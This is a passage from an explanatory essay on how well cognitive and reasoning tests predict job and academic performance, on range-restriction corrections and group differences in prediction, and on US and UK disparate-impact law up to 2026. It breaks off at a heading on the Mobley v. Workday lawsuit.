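
Here U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. The formula assumes that the employer hired on the test alone, which is rare. Researchers have other formulas for selection that combines several methods.

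*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) gives an example from tests much like Leila's. Across 11 studies with 4,149 people in total, tests built on a framework of formal logic correlated at 0.168 with supervisors' ratings. Dividing by √0.6 to correct for unreliability in the ratings raises the correlation to 0.217. Employees' scores were about 81% as spread out as applicants', so U is 1.24, and correcting for this narrower spread raises the estimate to about 0.27, more than a third of which comes from the two corrections.

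### From 0.51 to 0.31

The long-cited figure of 0.51 comes from a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who based it on Hunter's 1983 analysis of data from the GATB, the American employment service's test. Hunter did not have applicants' scores for each job, so he pooled employees' scores across many jobs and used the spread of the pooled scores as the spread among applicants. By this estimate, scores in a typical job were only 67% as spread out among employees as among applicants, which called for a large correction.

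In 2022, Paul Sackett and his colleagues cut the estimate to 0.31. They pointed out that in about 80% of the studies behind meta-analyses like these, researchers had tested people who already held the job. Employers had usually hired those people by some other method, which narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that it correlates with the test. For example, if an employer hires the top tenth of applicants on an interview that has a 0.5 correlation with the test, the new employees' test scores will still be 89% as spread out as the applicants'. The correlation would have to be about 0.81 to reduce the spread to Hunter's 67%.

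Many earlier meta-analyses took a large correction for range restriction from the few studies where employers had used the test to hire, then applied it to all the other studies. Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they had no sound estimate of the restriction, because they preferred a slight underestimate to an inflated figure.

In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected that range restriction can be substantial among existing employees too. Sackett's team agrees that this is possible and, in its reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, endorses correction whenever researchers have the information they need. But most of the original studies never recorded how employers had chosen their staff.

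Other critics argued that if restriction were much worse in studies that follow applicants, those studies should find lower raw correlations than studies of existing staff. Cucina and Hayes cite an analysis of clerical jobs that found raw correlations of 0.23 in studies that follow applicants and 0.21 in studies of existing staff, which suggests similar restriction in both.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, answer that the comparison should separate employers who used the scores to hire from those who ignored them. A 1984 meta-analysis that did this found an average correlation of 0.34 for existing staff, 0.30 for applicants whose scores the employer ignored, and 0.26 for applicants hired partly on their scores. These averages fit Sackett's argument, although they come from different jobs and employers.

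The reply also compares several estimates of restriction in the GATB data. The last column below shows the result of applying the simple formula to a correlation of 0.30.

| Source of the estimate | Employees' spread as a share of applicants' | 0.30 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter's analysis of the older studies | 67% | 0.42 |
| Salgado and Moscoso's reanalysis of those studies | 77% | 0.38 |
| The reanalysis, allowing for applicants to one job being more alike than the whole workforce | 86% | 0.34 |
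| A newer set of about 38,000 people, with the same allowance | 94% | 0.32 |

These figures support a much smaller correction than Hunter's, though probably one above zero. If the 0.31 has not been corrected for range restriction, using the 86% figure would raise it to about 0.35, still far below 0.51.

More recent studies give even lower estimates. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) estimates a corrected validity of 0.22 for this century, based on 153 samples. An early version of the analysis found a raw correlation of 0.16. The researchers suggested that the older data came mostly from manufacturing jobs, and that supervisors now also judge teamwork, which reasoning ability predicts less well.

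Cucina and Hayes find this paradoxical, because jobs have become more complex and ability tests have traditionally predicted performance best in complex jobs. Both could be true if supervisors now rate a wider range of behaviour. Critics also suspected that many recent studies were designed to promote newer tests over ability tests. Sackett and colleagues found no difference in validity between studies that reported an advantage for a new test and those that did not.

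The dispute continues. Six of the critics, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports continued use of the tests in both hiring and admissions.

Validity also varies widely around the average. Sackett and colleagues estimate that true validity has a standard deviation of 0.14 across settings, so about four in five settings would fall between 0.13 and 0.49. An accountancy firm could be near either end of that range.

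### What counts as performance

The choice of outcome changes the estimate more than the choice of correction does. Cucina and Hayes report these corrected validities for four types of reasoning test:

| Type of test | Supervisor ratings | Training results | Work simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Verbal | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quantitative | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
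| Logic-based | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.60, about 70% of people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half on the outcome, compared with 59% at 0.27. Hayes co-wrote the government report behind these figures, on tests for public-sector hiring, so this is partly an assessment by insiders. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. In a review for an Australian state government, *Psychometric testing for recruitment and selection in the NSW Public Service*, Bushnell, Rajendran and colleagues (2025) report correlations of 0.38 with objective measures of performance and 0.21 with supervisors' ratings. In *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) also found that ability tests predicted training success better than job performance.

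Cucina and Hayes conclude that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of job performance, because supervisors may see little of the work and may be rating popularity. Sackett and colleagues accept that ratings have problems, but distinguish what people can do from what they usually do. A soldier repairing a radio in front of an examiner is probably trying as hard as possible. Over a year, effort and reliability matter more, and an employer may care most about those.

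Training exams and simulations can also resemble the selection test. If some applicants are slow with an unfamiliar format in both, the format itself raises the correlation between the two scores. A firm that trains accountants for professional exams has good reason to value a test that predicts exam results, but it should be more cautious if the exam is only a requirement for starting a different kind of work.

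### Leaving the ability test out

Because ability tests show some of the widest score gaps between ethnic groups, employers have long faced a trade-off between predicting performance and hiring a diverse workforce. The lower validity estimates make this trade-off less severe.

*Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024), by Christopher Berry and colleagues, examined combinations of six selection methods: ability tests, structured interviews, biodata (questions about past experience), conscientiousness tests, integrity tests, and situational judgement tests, which ask how to handle a problem at work. Leaving out the ability test generally reduced adverse impact substantially, with little or no loss of validity. Employers still had to give up some validity to raise the lower-scoring group's selection rate to 80% of the other group's.

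Sackett and colleagues report that, under the old estimates, removing the ability test from the full set of six methods cut the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the new estimates, it falls only from 0.61 to 0.56.

The result assumes that an employer can use the other methods and weight them well, and that the average validities apply to its jobs. It also takes supervisors' ratings of overall performance as the goal. Two commentators on Sackett's work doubted that any real employer uses all six methods, though his team found similar results when it compared smaller sets with the same number of methods, with and without an ability test.

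An employer that removes the test without replacing it loses more predictive validity. If a structured interview has a validity of 0.42, an ability test has a validity of 0.31, and the two correlate at 0.2, their combined validity is about 0.48, so dropping the test lowers validity by 0.06. If the test's validity is only 0.22, dropping it lowers validity by 0.02.

Leila's firm can't interview every applicant, and its reasoning test is one of several cheap ways to shorten the list. Biodata have an average validity of 0.38, which is higher than that of ability tests, but the firm would need a large sample of past applicants to work out which answers predict success. Work samples and job knowledge tests also have higher validity than ability tests, but they are of little use for trainees who have yet to learn the job. A reasoning test may therefore be a defensible early screen, even for a firm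 that would leave it out of an ideal set of methods.

### Whether scores predict equally well in each group

Ability tests predict performance better for some groups than for others. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Berry and colleagues found average correlations between ability tests and performance of 0.33 in White and Asian samples, 0.30 in Hispanic samples and 0.24 in Black samples. If employers hired the top-scoring half of each group, about 61% of the White hires and 58% of the Black hires would perform in the top half of their group.

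The lower figure might mean that the test measures reasoning less well among Black test takers, or that supervisors rate Black employees less consistently. Range restriction could also contribute, because a shared cut score narrows the spread of scores more in a lower-scoring group. For range restriction alone to reduce 0.33 to 0.24, Black employees' scores would have to be only about 71% as spread out as White employees'. That would require very heavy reliance on the test in hiring. In the earlier example of a firm that hired on test scores alone, with a gap of 1.0 and half of the higher-scoring group passing, this ratio was 75%.

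### Whether one prediction line fits everyone

Even if the correlations are equal, the same score may correspond to different average performance in different groups. Psychologists check this by fitting one line that predicts performance from test scores, then comparing each group's actual results with it. In this sense, the test is biased against a group that does better than the line predicts and favours a group that does worse.

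Bushnell and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Berry and Zhao as evidence that ability tests may overpredict the job performance of Black Americans. This is the usual finding, although many critics of testing expect the tests to underpredict it.

A test can meet this standard and still exclude many capable people. Suppose two groups differ by 0.79 standard deviations on a test with a validity of 0.31, and a single line fits both perfectly. The line then predicts a gap in performance of only 0.31 × 0.79, or about 0.24. The employer, however, selects on the test, where the gap is more than three times as wide. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, the results are:

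| | Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Would be good performers | 50% | 40% |
| Pass the test | 50% | 21% |
| Good performers who pass | 60% | 30% |
| People who pass and are good performers | 60% | 57% |

"Good" here means better than the typical member of the higher-scoring group. An employer looking at the bottom row sees two groups of recruits who perform almost equally well, but a capable applicant from the lower-scoring group is half as likely to be selected as an equally capable applicant from the other group. Either more accurate prediction or a smaller gap on the test would shrink this difference.

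Unfamiliar notation should produce a different pattern. If arrows lower newcomers' test scores by one standard deviation but don't matter at work, newcomers should perform about 0.31 standard deviations better at work than their scores predict. Comparisons by race could easily miss this, since every ethnic group includes newcomers. An employer could look for it by comparing newcomers with other staff who had the same score. But unreliable ratings would shrink the observed difference to about 0.24, so the comparison would need roughly 130 newcomers and a much larger number of experienced staff, which would take years at a firm that hires 30 trainees a year.

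### Whether the performance measure is fair

All of these comparisons depend on the ratings or grades being correct. Suppose a test understates a group's future performance by 0.2 standard deviations, and supervisors underrate the same group by 0.2. The prediction line will fit the group's ratings because the two errors match. If supervisors underrate the group by 0.4, the test will appear to favour it.

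An employer can compare ratings with sales, error rates or the results of a work sample that assessors mark without knowing who produced it. Each of these measures has flaws, since managers may give some people better clients or more help, but agreement among several measures would be much more reassuring than ratings alone.

### Admissions tests

In admissions, researchers usually compare scores with first-year grades. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* reports that scores on tests of ability and achievement are consistently related to both academic and job performance. The SAT and ACT, the main American college entrance tests, cover school mathematics and English as well as reasoning, so they are only partly comparable with Leila's test.

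Most selective American colleges stopped requiring these tests in 2020, when the pandemic closed test centres. MIT restored its requirement in 2022, and in 2024 Dartmouth, Brown, Harvard and Caltech announced that they would do the same. Research published that year by the economists John Friedman and Bruce Sacerdote and the education researcher Michele Tine supported the change. At a group of highly selective private colleges, students with an SAT score of 1600 earned first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher, on a four-point scale, than students of similar background with 1200. The gap between students with high-school averages of 4.0 and 3.2 was less than 0.1 points. Researchers at Dartmouth also found that some disadvantaged applicants had withheld scores that would have helped them get in.

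The best-known counter-evidence is a 2020 study by Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark, which reported that among some 55,000 graduates of Chicago's public schools, high-school grades predicted who would finish college about five times as strongly as ACT scores did. The University of California stopped considering SAT and ACT scores in 2021, although its faculty task force had found that the scores predicted first-year grades better than high-school grades did.

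Range restriction may explain part of the conflict. Nearly everyone admitted to Dartmouth had excellent school grades, which left little variation to predict from. The Chicago graduates had a wide range of grades and went to many different colleges. The studies also measured different outcomes. Finishing a degree takes persistence, money and regular attendance, and school grades partly reflect persistence and attendance. Neither result shows what a less selective university should do.

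In admissions, studies have long found that the SAT tends to overpredict the first-year grades of Black and Hispanic students and underpredict those of women. Women's choice of courses explains some of the underprediction, because some subjects are graded more strictly than others. Grades are also an imperfect measure of ability, since a student with a 20-hour-a-week job may get lower marks than an equally able classmate without one.

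The LSAT is closer to a pure reasoning test. Within a law school, LSAT scores typically have a correlation of around 0.4 with first-year grades, among students the school admitted partly for their scores. Removing the logic games barely changed this correlation.

### Tests that AI writes or scores

Almost none of this evidence comes from tests with AI-written items or AI scoring. In 2023, Sackett and colleagues wrote that there were not yet enough studies to compare games and automatically scored essays with older methods. *Cognitive Ability Testing in the Workplace*, a 2025 editorial on new approaches by Kato, Cheban-Gore and colleagues, introduces a study of game-like tests, but that study is about how applicants react to them. For their review, Bushnell and colleagues could not obtain any evidence from test providers to support the providers' claims of validity, although the state had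 approved 84 tests by 2021.

A new test may predict performance less well than an old one even if their scores are correlated. Scores on the two games that Leutner and colleagues studied correlated at 0.5 with scores on conventional questions. If those questions have a validity of 0.31, and the games predict performance only through what both tests measure, the games' validity would be about 0.16. About 55% of the people who scored in the top half on the games would then be good performers, compared with 50% by chance. The games might predict better if they also measure something else that matters at work, but only a study with performance data could show that.

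Even for conventional tests, the recent estimate of 0.22 comes from studies published between 2000 and 2021, before applicants had ChatGPT. An unsupervised test may now predict performance less well than the same questions did then, because some applicants answer with help from AI.

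## How courts and agencies treat tests with unequal results

An American employer whose test passes one racial group more often than another may have to prove in court that the test is related to the job. This requirement comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In 1971 the Supreme Court decided that the law covers neutral rules with unequal effects, and in 1991 Congress added that principle to the statute. Since June 2026 the Justice Department has argued that federal agencies apply the principle far too broadly.

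### One logic test, three steps

Suppose a firm in Ohio uses Leila's 20-item test with the same cut score of 13. Of 1,000 White applicants, 500 (50%) pass, and of 500 Black applicants, 170 (34%) pass. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel summarises the three steps of a claim in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

The applicants must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Here the practice is the test with its cut score. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.68, well under four-fifths, and the difference between them is 5.9 standard errors, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

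The firm then has to show that the test is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might show that trainees with higher scores pass more of their accountancy exams, and that people who score below 13 usually struggle. On the traditional reading, the firm has to connect the scores to the job, so a brochure saying that the test measures reasoning wouldn't be enough.

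Even if the firm manages this, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparate impact. The arrows matter most at this point, because the applicants could propose the same 20 inferences in plain English. Suppose a trial found that the worded version predicts exam results equally well and that 50% of White and 42% of Black applicants pass it. Rewriting the items would cost almost nothing, so the firm would have trouble explaining a refusal. But if the worded version did not narrow the gap, as DeShon and colleagues found when they reworded Wason's puzzle, the applicants would lose at this step even if the arrows served no purpose.

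Leila would have no Title VII claim based on her history degree, because the law covers traits such as race and sex, not field of study. A test can therefore be needlessly hard for people new to its notation and still be lawful if those people are equally common in every protected group. Applicants who win a disparate-impact case can get back pay and sometimes the job, but federal law reserves punitive damages for intentional discrimination.

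### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

*Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) began at a power station in North Carolina that had kept its Black workers in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect in 1965, the company began requiring new recruits to the better departments to pass two tests, the Wonderlic and a test of mechanical comprehension, in addition to having a high-school diploma. The pass marks were close to the median for high-school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed. The Supreme Court noted figures from another employer, where 58% of White and 6% of Black people passed a set of tests that included these two.

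White employees without diplomas or test scores were already doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that good intentions were no defence. The company had to show that its requirements were related to job performance, and it failed to do so.

In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the employer did have a study, but the Court found it badly flawed. A paper mill used the Wonderlic and the Beta, a nonverbal intelligence test, and shortly before the trial it hired a psychologist to compare workers' scores with supervisors' ratings. The Beta correlated significantly with ratings in only three of eight lines of work, and the supervisors had no clear standard for ranking people. The psychologist had also studied mostly White, experienced workers in senior jobs, while the mill was testing younger, less experienced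 applicants, many of them not White. Psychologists still debate the problems with poor ratings and studies of existing staff, and since *Albemarle* these problems can also count against an employer in court.

Connecticut tried a different defence, arguing that its final promotions made up for a test's unequal results. It had given a written test to employees who wanted to become welfare supervisors, and about 80% of White and 54% of Black candidates passed. The state then promoted 11 of all 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of all 259 White candidates (14%). In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court held by five votes to four that this "bottom line" did not excuse the test. Title VII protects each person's chance to compete, and promoting some Black candidates did not restore that chance to those the test had eliminated. The Ohio firm could therefore lose over its logic test even if its final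 hires were balanced.

*Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989) made disparate-impact claims harder to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were non-White and most workers in better jobs were White. The Court held that these figures were not enough and that workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. It also held that an employer only had to produce evidence of a business reason for the practice, and the workers then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

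Congress reversed that last holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, a burden that includes persuading the court. Plaintiffs must still identify the specific practice they are challenging, unless the employer's methods are too entangled to separate. A test with a recorded score and a fixed cutoff is among the easiest practices to identify.

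### Ricci and throwing out the results

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 25 of 43 White candidates, 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates passed. The top ten scorers were all White, and under the city's rules only they were eligible for the eight vacancies. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Seventeen White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

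The successful candidates won in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), by five votes to four. The Court held that discarding results because of those candidates' race is discrimination, unless the employer has a strong basis in evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case. A gap in pass rates alone does not provide that basis, since the employer might have a good defence. New Haven lacked strong evidence either that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative.

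Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion in *Ricci* left employers free to consider fairness to every group while designing a test. The Ohio firm could therefore drop the arrows before anyone sits the test with little legal risk under that ruling. If it waited for the scores and then cancelled them because too few Black applicants had passed, it would need to show why it expected to lose in court. The 1991 Act also forbids it from adding marks for one group to make up the difference.

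### A test that survived and two that failed

*Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned Test 21, an 80-question test of vocabulary, reading and verbal skill for police recruits in Washington, DC. From 1968 to 1971, 57% of Black applicants and 13% of White applicants failed it. The Supreme Court upheld the test, ruling that the Constitution, unlike Title VII, forbids only intentional discrimination. It also ruled that the link between Test 21 and results in police training was enough to meet the statutory standard. In dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that nobody had shown a link between training marks and police work.

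In 2009, a federal judge, Nicholas Garaufis, ruled against New York City over its fire department's 1999 and 2002 entrance exams, which were meant to measure abilities such as deductive and inductive reasoning. About 90% of White candidates and 60% of Black candidates passed the 1999 exam. About 97% of White candidates and 85% of Black candidates passed the 2002 exam. Garaufis held that the city had not shown that either exam was job-related, and found that it had not based its pass marks on what the job required. In 2014, the city agreed to pay about $98 million.

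| Test | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington police, Test 21 | 87% | 43% | 0.49 | Employer won |
| Connecticut welfare supervisors | 80% | 54% | 0.68 | Employer lost its "bottom line" defence |
| New York firefighters, 1999 | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | Employer lost |
| New York firefighters, 2002 | 97% | 85% | 0.88 | Employer lost |
| New Haven fire lieutenants | 58% | 32% | 0.54 | Employer lost for discarding the results |

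The Washington police test survived despite having the lowest ratio in the table, while the New York fire department exam with the highest ratio failed even though it comfortably met the four-fifths rule. So many people took New York's exams that chance could not explain even the smaller gap. The outcomes differed because of the evidence connecting each test to something the employer needed, and fairly modest evidence was enough in Washington.

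### The Uniform Guidelines

In 1978, the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* to replace two conflicting sets of federal rules. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule and describe three kinds of evidence an employer can use to defend a test.

Criterion-related evidence comes from studies like those in the previous section. Content evidence shows that the test is a representative sample of the work, like a typing test for typists. Construct evidence shows that the test measures a characteristic and that it matters for doing the job well.

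An employer can't justify a logic test by the easiest route, which is to show that its content matches the work. The Guidelines rule out relying mainly on this content evidence for tests of traits like intelligence or aptitude, because linking a puzzle to the job depends on a theory about how people think. An item with arrow notation could count as a sample of the work for someone who will write formal specifications, but hardly for a trainee accountant.

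That leaves the Ohio firm with a criterion study, but it probably has too few people for one. Cucina and Hayes report a raw correlation of 0.168 for logic-based tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 275 trainees, which would take about nine years to recruit at 30 a year. The Guidelines let employers use a study done elsewhere if the jobs are similar enough, so a small firm depends heavily on what its test vendor has published.

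The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content evidence and 25 for construct evidence. Some of these, such as the averages and spread of the scores, are hard to call excessive, but most small employers probably could not complete a list this long without a consultant.

### The June 2026 opinion

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the agency's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. Starting from *Washington v. Davis*, the office argued that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, so a law may not push employers into treating people differently by race. It reasoned that nearly every way of choosing staff affects some group more than another, and that an employer facing liability for those effects will be tempted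 to hire for numerical balance between groups, as New Haven was tempted to discard its exams.

The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. It would treat disparate impact the same way, as a tool for detecting hidden intent. To that end it proposes three limits:

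- Selection methods, including aptitude tests, SAT scores and diploma requirements, are presumptively job-related. Only an irrational or arbitrary practice with no plausible link to the job can create liability.
- Applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The alternative must serve the employer just as well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgement should stand.

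On this reading, the Guidelines are unlawful because they make employers validate practices that the law should presume to be valid.

The Ohio applicants would find the last limit very hard to meet. They may be right that the plain-English items predict performance just as well, but to prove it they would need a study large enough to tell a correlation of 0.17 from one of 0.07, which would take about 1,500 trainees on each version of the test. At most firms the question will always be reasonably debatable, so the side with the burden of proof will lose.

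The opinion could even discourage an employer from fixing the items, because the office writes that a race-neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A firm would have a good defense if it removed arrows because accountants don't need them, but it might not if its emails showed that it removed them to close a racial gap and a court adopted the office's view.

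### The reply, and how strong the opinion is

A group of former EEOC leaders, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, responded on 1 July. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of their statement, reports that they accuse the Justice Department of ignoring the text of Title VII. Since 1964 the statute has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that describes an effect rather than a motive. The former leaders also object that the department relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined, while ignoring how the majority reconciled the two parts of the law. They consider *Callais*, a dispute about race-based congressional districts, a poor guide to hiring, and say the department offers no evidence that the existing rules pressure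 employers into race-based decisions.

The former officials have the stronger argument about the statute. Congress told employers to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour reverses that burden. The list of presumptively job-related practices also includes aptitude tests and high-school diplomas, the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel responds that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of hidden discriminatory intent, given the company's segregated facilities and when it introduced the tests. That is a fair point about the history, but the Court decided the case on the basis that the company had no such intent.

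The office added the words "equally effective", in square brackets, to its quotation from the statute. Congress tied the meaning of an alternative practice to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*. A 1988 opinion by four justices gives some support to the stricter reading, that an alternative must be equally effective. The point is therefore open, but the statute doesn't settle it in the employer's favour.

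The constitutional worry is harder to dismiss. The *Ricci* majority expressly left open whether fear of a disparate-impact suit could ever justify race-conscious action under the Constitution, and the current Supreme Court may well be receptive to a constitutional challenge. Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), expects the department's arguments to appear in future challenges to disparate-impact liability.

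Title VII already lets businesses hire based on performance, though acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department's opinion would let them do so, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The dispute is over who must show that a test is related to performance, and how strong the evidence must be.

### What has gone and what remains

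Two of the four agencies that adopted the Guidelines have now abandoned them. OPM, the Civil Service Commission's successor, dropped them effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, though federal agencies must still use job-related methods based on a sound analysis of the job. The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs' *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) ended the Labor Department's copy, which applied to federal contractors, on 26 October.

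The other two agencies, the EEOC and the Justice Department, have submitted rescissions for White House review. The White House's list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, shows that both arrived on 16 October 2026 and were still pending on 21 October. The EEOC had planned to publish its final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027, but National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes such dates as aspirations.

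None of this repeals the statute or overturns *Griggs*. The opinion binds only the EEOC, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out, and courts can still reject it. Rejected applicants can still sue after filing a charge with the EEOC. SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, reported in August 2026 that New York and New Jersey had recently expanded disparate-impact liability in employment, and that Illinois and Maryland had codified it. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota also recognise it.

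An employer that uses a vendor's test can still face legal claims over it. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, a 2026 article by lawyers in the Daily Report, predicts that applicants will bring claims against the employer that used the tool, though in *Mobley v. Workday* a court is considering whether a software company can be liable as well.

The agencies' retreat may matter more than these reassurances suggest. The EEOC has already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Ogletree Deakins, another law firm. A rejected applicant knows her own result but not the pass rates of other applicants, which a government investigator could demand before anyone went to court. The EEOC also plans to propose ending the duty to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. If employers stop keeping those records, applicants will struggle to prove a disparity, even though the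 law hasn't changed.

Employers would also lose out, because they could use the Guidelines to predict what a court was likely to accept. Judges may go on using the same validation principles, since these come from psychology and earlier cases, but the National Law Review calls this an open question. A firm that discards its validation study because the federal rule has gone could lose its best defence.

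### Admissions

University applicants have much weaker rights than job applicants against a test with unequal results. Title VII covers jobs, while universities fall under Title VI of the same Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. Congress has never added a disparate-impact rule to Title VI. Federal agencies wrote such rules into their regulations instead.

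For a time, people could sue over unequal effects in education. In 1989 a federal judge stopped New York State from awarding scholarships on SAT scores alone, in a case brought under the parallel law on sex discrimination. Young women made up just over half of the competitors but won only about 28% of the most prestigious awards. The state said it was rewarding achievement in high school, but the SAT's makers had designed it to predict college grades, so the state's use of the test was a validity problem as much as a legal one.

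In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Martha Sandoval had sued under the Title VI regulations because Alabama offered its driving test only in English. The ruling left agencies to enforce their own rules against unequal effects.

The Justice Department then removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 9 December 2025, and it will no longer investigate such claims (Hartz, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*). Other agencies have separate regulations, but the president had already ordered all of them to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Environmental Protection Agency's own rescission was awaiting White House approval in October 2026.

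Some states fill part of the gap. California's rules for state-funded programmes cover discriminatory effects and allow private suits, and the Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 does the same for state and local government. In the best-known recent victory over an admissions test, students and community groups used California law to sue the University of California over the SAT and ACT. In 2020 a judge temporarily barred the university from using the scores, mainly because disabled applicants were less likely to find a place to sit the tests during the pandemic. The university settled in 2021 and agreed not to consider the scores, so no court had to decide whether the questions were biased.

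### When a format screens out disabled people

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 comes closer than Title VII to dealing with construct-irrelevant difficulty directly. It forbids an employer to use a test that screens out, or tends to screen out, a person with a disability unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Because screening out one person is enough, a blind applicant who can't do a figural matrix test can challenge it without statistics on pass rates.

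The Act also requires employers to choose and give tests so that the results reflect the skills they are meant to measure, and not an applicant's impaired sight, hearing, speech or hand movement, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. A proofreading job may require a reading test, but a test of reasoning should not measure how well applicants see. Under the EEOC's guidance, the principle also applies to dyslexia, and an employer should not insist on a written test for an applicant who has explained beforehand that they can't read it. The two blind candidates challenged the LSAT's logic games under the Act's similar rules for admissions exams.

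Terri Brookes, who has Asperger's syndrome, applied to Britain's Government Legal Service in 2015 to become a trainee lawyer. The first stage was a multiple-choice test of judgement in work situations. She asked to write short answers instead, because she found it hard to choose among options about imaginary situations. The service refused. She scored 12 out of 22, and the pass mark was 14. An employment tribunal found that the format had put her at a disadvantage because of her condition, and in 2017 an appeal tribunal agreed. The service was entitled to test decision-making but could have done so in another way.

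Leila couldn't use any of these rules, because unfamiliarity with arrows is not a disability. But they show that a legal system can assess whether a test's format keeps an individual applicant from showing the ability being tested, without first comparing two groups' average scores.

### Essop and the unexplained gap

Leila's firm is in Britain, where the Equality Act 2010 governs unequal results. A rule that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can show it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

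The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff to pass a generic test, the Core Skills Assessment, before promotion to certain grades. A 2010 report found that the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the White rate, and that the rate for candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. The odds of either gap arising by chance were about one in a thousand. Nobody could say why the gaps existed. The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to explain them. That requirement would have ended most claims, because people who fail a test seldom have the data to work out what is wrong with it.

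In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lady Hale wrote that the Act requires a causal link between the test and the disadvantage, which statistics can establish, but does not require an explanation of that link. She also noted that not every member of the group has to be at a disadvantage. The Home Office's own figures showed that some minority candidates passed.

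The ruling left employers two ways to defend a claim. The Home Office could show that a particular claimant had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing or not finishing the test. It could also try to justify the test itself. The Court did not decide these questions and sent the case back to the employment tribunal.

After *Essop*, a British employer has to justify its test once the test has produced the gap, whatever the cause. The Justice Department, by contrast, holds that applicants must first rule out outside causes such as earlier schooling. If Leila belonged to an ethnic group that passed her firm's test less often, she could bring a claim without mentioning the arrow. Mentioning it would still help her, because a firm that could have written "if ... then" will find it hard to argue that the arrow was proportionate.

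## Laws and lawsuits on automated screening

If an employer buys an unfair test from a vendor, an applicant has to work out which company to challenge. In the United States, the employer is usually responsible because it chose the test and acted on the scores. Outsourcing the screening does not remove the legal risk, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). Since 1 October 2026, a Connecticut statute has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated technology, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). A central issue in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether an applicant can also sue the vendor.

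### Mobley v. Workday

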